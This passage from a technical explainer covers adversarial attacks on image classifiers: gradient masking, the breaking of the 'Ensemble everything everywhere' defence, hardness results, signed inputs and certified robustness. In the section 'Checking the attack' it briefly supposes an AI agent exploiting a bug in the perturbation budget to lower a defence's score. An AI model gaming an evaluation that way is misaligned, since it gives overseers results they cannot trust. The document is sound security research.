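Both measures distinguish PGD training from the two suspect defences. They take little compute, since they need only a short PGD run, and they can show that one defence masks its gradients more than another.

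But the lowest scores belong to an undefended network, which PGD fooled on every picture. A low score means that the gradient at the picture is a poor guide to the best direction, which can happen without any defence and may not hinder an attack that takes many steps. Gomes also proposes treating a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as a sixth warning sign. The undefended network counts against that proposal, because its gap of 43 points is larger than the 37-point gap for adversarial interpolation.

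The measures are more useful as a warning sign for networks that are supposed to be robust. A network that keeps 70% accuracy under PGD but has a similarity of 0.45 is worth examining further if other robust networks score around 0.7. The values also depend on the network's architecture, so Gomes recommends comparing each defence with a network of the same design that is known to be robust. Such a network may not exist for an unusual defence, although evaluators would need the measure most in that case.

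### A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a three-part defence that combined high accuracy on ordinary images with apparently strong robustness. They reported up to 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training and with only one run of the network per image.

The defense first makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions, adding random noise before and after scaling each one back up. The code also applies small random shifts and changes of colour and contrast. The network processes all the copies together. A small classifier is attached to each of several layers, so that the middle layers also produce predictions. The defense then combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop a few fooled layers from determining the result.

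CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest score from all of that class's scores. It sorts the scores for each class and uses the one at a fixed rank, which is the third highest in the released code. The second highest is enough for an example with three layers and two classes:

| Layer | Logits (cat, dog) | After subtraction (cat, dog) |
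|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Second | 4, 1 | 0, −3 |
| Third | 1, 9 | −8, 0 |

An attacker has fooled the third layer so thoroughly that "dog" would have a higher average score across the layers than "cat", 4.33 to 3.33. CrossMax gives "cat" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of −2, so the network still predicts "cat".

The rule also hides most of the gradient. The score for "dog" comes from the first layer alone. If the attacker raises the second layer's "dog" logit from 1 to 1.5, neither final score changes, so the gradient through that layer is zero, and the same is true of the third layer. When a larger change alters the order of the scores, the gradient suddenly passes through a different layer, much as it does when the winners change in a k-winners-take-all network.

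There was good reason to believe in the defence, because it had done well under AutoAttack and its gradients seemed meaningful to people. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced a picture with cat-like features. This suggested that attacks could follow the gradient, at least over large distances. Researchers had also seen similar pictures from networks that really were robust.

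*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that two existing tests would have revealed the masking. The first plots the loss around a picture along two directions, one towards an adversarial example and a random one at right angles to it. The plotted surface was covered in sharp spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, although a large dip remained, and averaging over many random choices also removed most of the spikes. In the second, the planted-example test, the original evaluation code found only 60% of the planted examples.

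The evaluators trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with familiar techniques, using a budget of 8/255 for every attack. The attacks in the fourth to sixth rows each add something to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
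| Gradients averaged with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a logit loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' votes in both the forward and backward passes, attacking that version, and testing the resulting images on the real defence. Against some earlier defences, replacing a component in both passes had worked less well than BPDA, which replaces it only in the backward pass, so both are worth trying.

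The second attack used Auto-PGD with 100 draws per step. It started with a perturbation budget three times the allowed limit, reduced it to twice the limit, and spent the last 40% of its iterations within the limit. This lets the attack find a promising direction before it has to meet the constraint. With 1,000 steps, it reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100.

AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on about 27% of images, while the best attacks together fooled it on about 78%. AutoAttack therefore found only about a third of the adversarial examples that could be found. If the 60% score on the planted-example test was also AutoAttack's, the planted examples were easier to find than the natural ones, and even a much better score on that test would not have shown that the defence was robust.

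The evaluators used only 100 pictures, so the 10.9% figure has a margin of error of about six points. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the original figure was about 51 points higher. The defence may have a little real robustness, or a better attack may reduce the figure to zero.

Meaningful gradients turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have them, but networks that are easy to fool can have them too, as researchers had already seen with an earlier defence called ME-Net. The evaluators still think the multi-resolution method is useful for other purposes, such as generating images and interpreting what a network has learned.

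### Checking the attack

In the first version of that evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. A pixel that started at 120 could reach 128 after one stage, 136 after two and 144 after three. The final changes were ten times larger than the defence allowed, so the attack results were wrong. Fort found the bug, and the corrected version also includes results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

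Most of the errors described so far made defences look stronger than they were, but this one made a defence look weaker. The evaluators now recommend saving the final pictures to disk and testing them with a separate program that contains none of the attack's code. That program can check that each picture differs from the original by no more than the budget allows, then run the unmodified defence on it.

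Such a check would matter even more if AI agents took over the work. An agent that simply tried to lower a defence's accuracy could find and exploit a bug like the one above, unless a separate program enforced the budget. Breaking a defence now mostly means trying known techniques, which seems well suited to automation. But the agents in the *Claudini* experiments had a clear number to minimise, while the attacker of a new defence must first work out which component is hiding the gradient.

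## Can hiding gradients ever give real protection?

Hiding a network's gradients does not remove its adversarial examples, so it can protect the network only by making them harder to find. Athalye and colleagues do not count this extra work as robustness. They write that if two networks are equally robust but an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, the robustness "has not increased".

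Making an attack ten times slower gives little protection. At one second per picture, attacking 10,000 pictures takes just under three hours. At ten seconds, it takes 28 hours, or about three if the work is split across ten processors. The slowdown also tends not to last, because only the first attacker has to work out how to get around the defense. After Athalye and colleagues published BPDA, anyone attacking a defense that used rounding could copy the method.

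Real attackers have limited computing power, and most of cryptography depends on that limit. Someone who could test 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. People trust such keys because trying them all would take far too long and decades of research have found no practical shortcut. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work by ten, or even by a few hundred, has neither advantage.

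### What an operator can withhold

An operator who runs a network as an online service can hide much more than its gradients. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender might keep the weights secret, but they think a convincing threat model should assume that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. The table shows what the usual restrictions achieve.

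| Measure | Attacks it rules out | Attacks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | FGSM, PGD and others that backpropagate through the network itself | Query attacks and transfer attacks |
| Returning only labels | SPSA, Square and others that need scores | HopSkipJump and other label-based attacks, copies trained on the labels, and transfer attacks |
| Limiting queries | Attacks that need more queries than the limit | Transfer attacks from networks that the attacker trains without queries |

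Obfuscating gradients is mostly redundant if the network's weights are secret. But some obfuscation also hinders query attacks, as the random ensembles did with the Square attack, so it may still add some protection when the weights are secret.

Query limits depend on whether the operator can tell users apart. At 100 queries a day, a 20,000-query attack takes 200 days from one account, but an attacker with 200 accounts can finish it in a day.

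Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue for secrecy. They argue that operators can prevent white-box attacks by guarding the weights and mostly counter query attacks with rate limits. That leaves transfer attacks, which need only one submission to the target. They tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as the attacker's surrogates and the rest as targets.

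Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. Undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 networks by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended networks, even the weakest defended surrogate did better than the undefended ones, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an operator can benefit from hiding whether its network has a defence.

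The benefit seems fragile. It is largest for an undefended network whose attacker wrongly expects a defence, and an attacker with two attempts can submit one picture made on a defended surrogate and one made on an undefended surrogate. The same experiments suggest that transfer attacks are more dangerous than earlier tests indicated, because those tests used only undefended surrogates, which could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

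None of these restrictions removes any adversarial examples. They can protect a service well against attackers with few resources, but if the weights leak, an attacker can run PGD on the network and fool it as easily as if the operator had published the weights.

### Hard in the worst case

A defender might hope for a proof that finding adversarial examples is infeasible. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves a result that sounds similar: deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is *NP-complete*. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method solves every case of one. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so that fooling the network means finding values that make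 the formula true.

But the theorem also covers ordinary undefended networks, which PGD fools on nearly every picture. It rules out a fast attack that works on every possible ReLU network, including those built to encode difficult puzzles. Training has no particular tendency to produce networks that encode such puzzles. Marro and Lombardi also computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated that distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

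They also prove that finding weights that make a network robust, even at a single input, belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still. They suggest that this explains why attacks keep succeeding. That may be right, but this result also covers only the worst case.

Their own proposal, Counter-Attack, has the defender attack every picture it receives. If someone has pushed a picture across a class boundary with a change of at most ε, the original is within ε of the altered picture and gets a different answer. An exact search within ε is therefore certain to find a picture that the network classifies differently. The system can then refuse to answer, so no attack within ε succeeds.

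However, the defender now has to solve an NP-hard problem for each picture. Refusing every picture near a boundary would also make the system useless with an undefended network, because nearly every ordinary picture is within ε of a boundary.

### Signing the input

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, found a case in which the attacker's difficulty does rest on a hard problem. They used digital signatures. A secret key produces a short signature for a message, and a matching public key lets anyone check it. Without the secret key, there is no known practical way to sign a new message. Their construction works with any classifier, including a fragile one:

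1. For each picture, generate a new pair of keys and sign the picture with the secret key.
2. Attach the signature and the public key to the picture. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, which has enough redundancy for a reader to recover the key after many changes.
3. Before classifying, recover the public key and check the signature. If the check fails, report tampering. If it succeeds, classify the picture as usual.

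The attacker may change a limited number of entries in this combined input. Changing the picture makes the signature invalid, and producing a new signature requires the secret key. Because of the error-correcting code, replacing the public key with one of the attacker's own takes more changes than the limit allows. Changing only the signature doesn't alter the picture, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

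An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one is valid for the altered picture. The signature is short, so replacing it uses little of the allowed perturbation. Adversarial examples therefore exist almost as close to each input as before, but an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of finding one for an input the classifier gets right.

The proof assumes that certain functions are easy to compute but exponentially hard to reverse, and that the attacker's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Distance is the number of changed entries, and the classifier may refuse to answer. A second construction avoids refusals by repeating the signature many times. Efficient attackers then almost never succeed, while those with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time. This construction works for one specially designed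 task and can't protect an arbitrary classifier.

Someone also has to sign the picture before the attacker gets it. A camera that signed its photographs could expose later editing, but not a sticker that was already on the road sign when it was photographed. An attacker allowed to replace the whole input can generate new keys and sign anything. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with ordinary image classification. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already shown that, under the same measure of distance, efficient attacks always exist for one simple kind of data, in which every entry is independent of the others.

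### Why this does not rescue rounded or saturated networks

Neither the signature check nor rounding has a useful derivative, but BPDA defeats only rounding. An attacker can ignore the signature check on the backward pass and follow the inner classifier's gradients to a picture the classifier would misclassify, but the attack still fails because the new picture has no valid signature. Signatures also don't become gradually more valid, so a search can't approach a valid one step by step. BPDA works on rounding because a rounded pixel follows the original pixel's brightness on average. Saturation is an even weaker defense, since rescaling the logits often undoes it.

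Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and its data are easy to generate, then there is an efficient way to generate logical puzzles that nearly always have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve with more than a negligible chance. A designer who claims lasting protection from the difficulty of finding adversarial inputs is therefore also claiming to have a source of such puzzles. Nobody has shown that rounding or saturation provides one, and the attacks in earlier sections suggest that neither does.

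### How much more computation does one side need?

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker submit any input that the defender can't distinguish from ordinary ones, instead of limiting how far an input may change. They prove that every classification task that is learnable with the available resources has a single attack that fools every much smaller defender, a single defence that withstands every much smaller attacker, or both.

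"Much smaller" means with less than roughly the square root of the other side's computation. For a defender with 10¹⁸ operations, the theorem would cover only attackers with fewer than about a billion. The guarantees are also weak. At one setting, the defence either limits the error rate under attack to 25% or flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.005 percentage points. The theorem concerns what can exist and does not make current image classifiers safe.

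For tasks with many correct answers, their conclusion is more favourable to the defender. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct one such task in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can beat every defence that publishes a fixed model. The task requires long chains of sequential work and is very different from recognising photographs. For image classifiers, they cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the tested defences that adapt at test time improved on fixed ones.

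(Their summary of Garg and colleagues goes slightly too far. It implies that no classifier for the signed task can resist unlimited attackers. The theorem covers only classifiers that an efficient learning algorithm can produce.)

### A guarantee against every attack

*Certified robustness* relies on a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input within a stated distance alters the network's answer. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Hiding gradients can't make the certified robustness look better than it is, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack having failed.

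Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding noise. Their *smoothed* classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common answer wins. If the top class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has p_B, the answer is constant for every change with a Euclidean length below

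R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The worst case in the proof is a classifier that gives the top class to exactly 99% of the noisy copies and whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. This boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the picture, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the picture less than that, more than half of the noisy copies still get the top class. Any other classifier with the same 99% does at least as well.

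The theorem assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, which may round, saturate or have no gradients. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The estimate leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can force the system to abstain, even inside the certified radius, by pushing the top class's probability close to one half.

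### Limiting the slope everywhere

A certificate can also come from a network's *Lipschitz constant*, without sampling. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the length of the change to its input. When the sign of a single output f(x) decides between two classes, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. Because K limits the slope everywhere, not only at the original picture, the output can't be flat there and then change abruptly nearby, as it did in the first section's example.

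Getting a small K for a deep network is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 that limit is about a million, which makes the radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a decade of this work, explains how such networks produce a certificate in a single forward pass.

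Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Method and test data | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
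| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 3 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The smoothing results date from 2019, so that method can now do at least this well. They are already well ahead of LipNeXt's at a radius of 1, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and requires 100,000 runs of the network. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic, and more of its computation happens during training. Hu and colleagues trained the largest ImageNet model on two machines with eight H100 processors each. The CIFAR-10 network in the table has 512 million parameters and also needed extra training images from a diffusion model.

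LipNeXt is still much less accurate than undefended networks on ImageNet. The undefended networks that Fenaux and colleagues used as targets averaged 75.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt at its smaller radius and 41.0% at its larger one.

The guarantees also cover only small changes. A radius of 0.14 covers changing one number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 of the 3,072 numbers by one step each. The usual per-pixel budget allows eight steps in every number at once, which is a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Even the certificate at 0.42 covers a per-pixel budget of just under two steps. Leaderboard scores for adversarially trained networks therefore apply to much larger changes, but without a proof.

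Critics object to measuring changes to a picture by ℓp distance, a family of measures that includes both Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small under such a measure, and many can't control every pixel. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) presents this objection but defends the measures, partly because nobody can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing. The limitation still matters in practice, because even the one-pixel sideways shift mentioned in the first section can take a picture well outside a certified radius.
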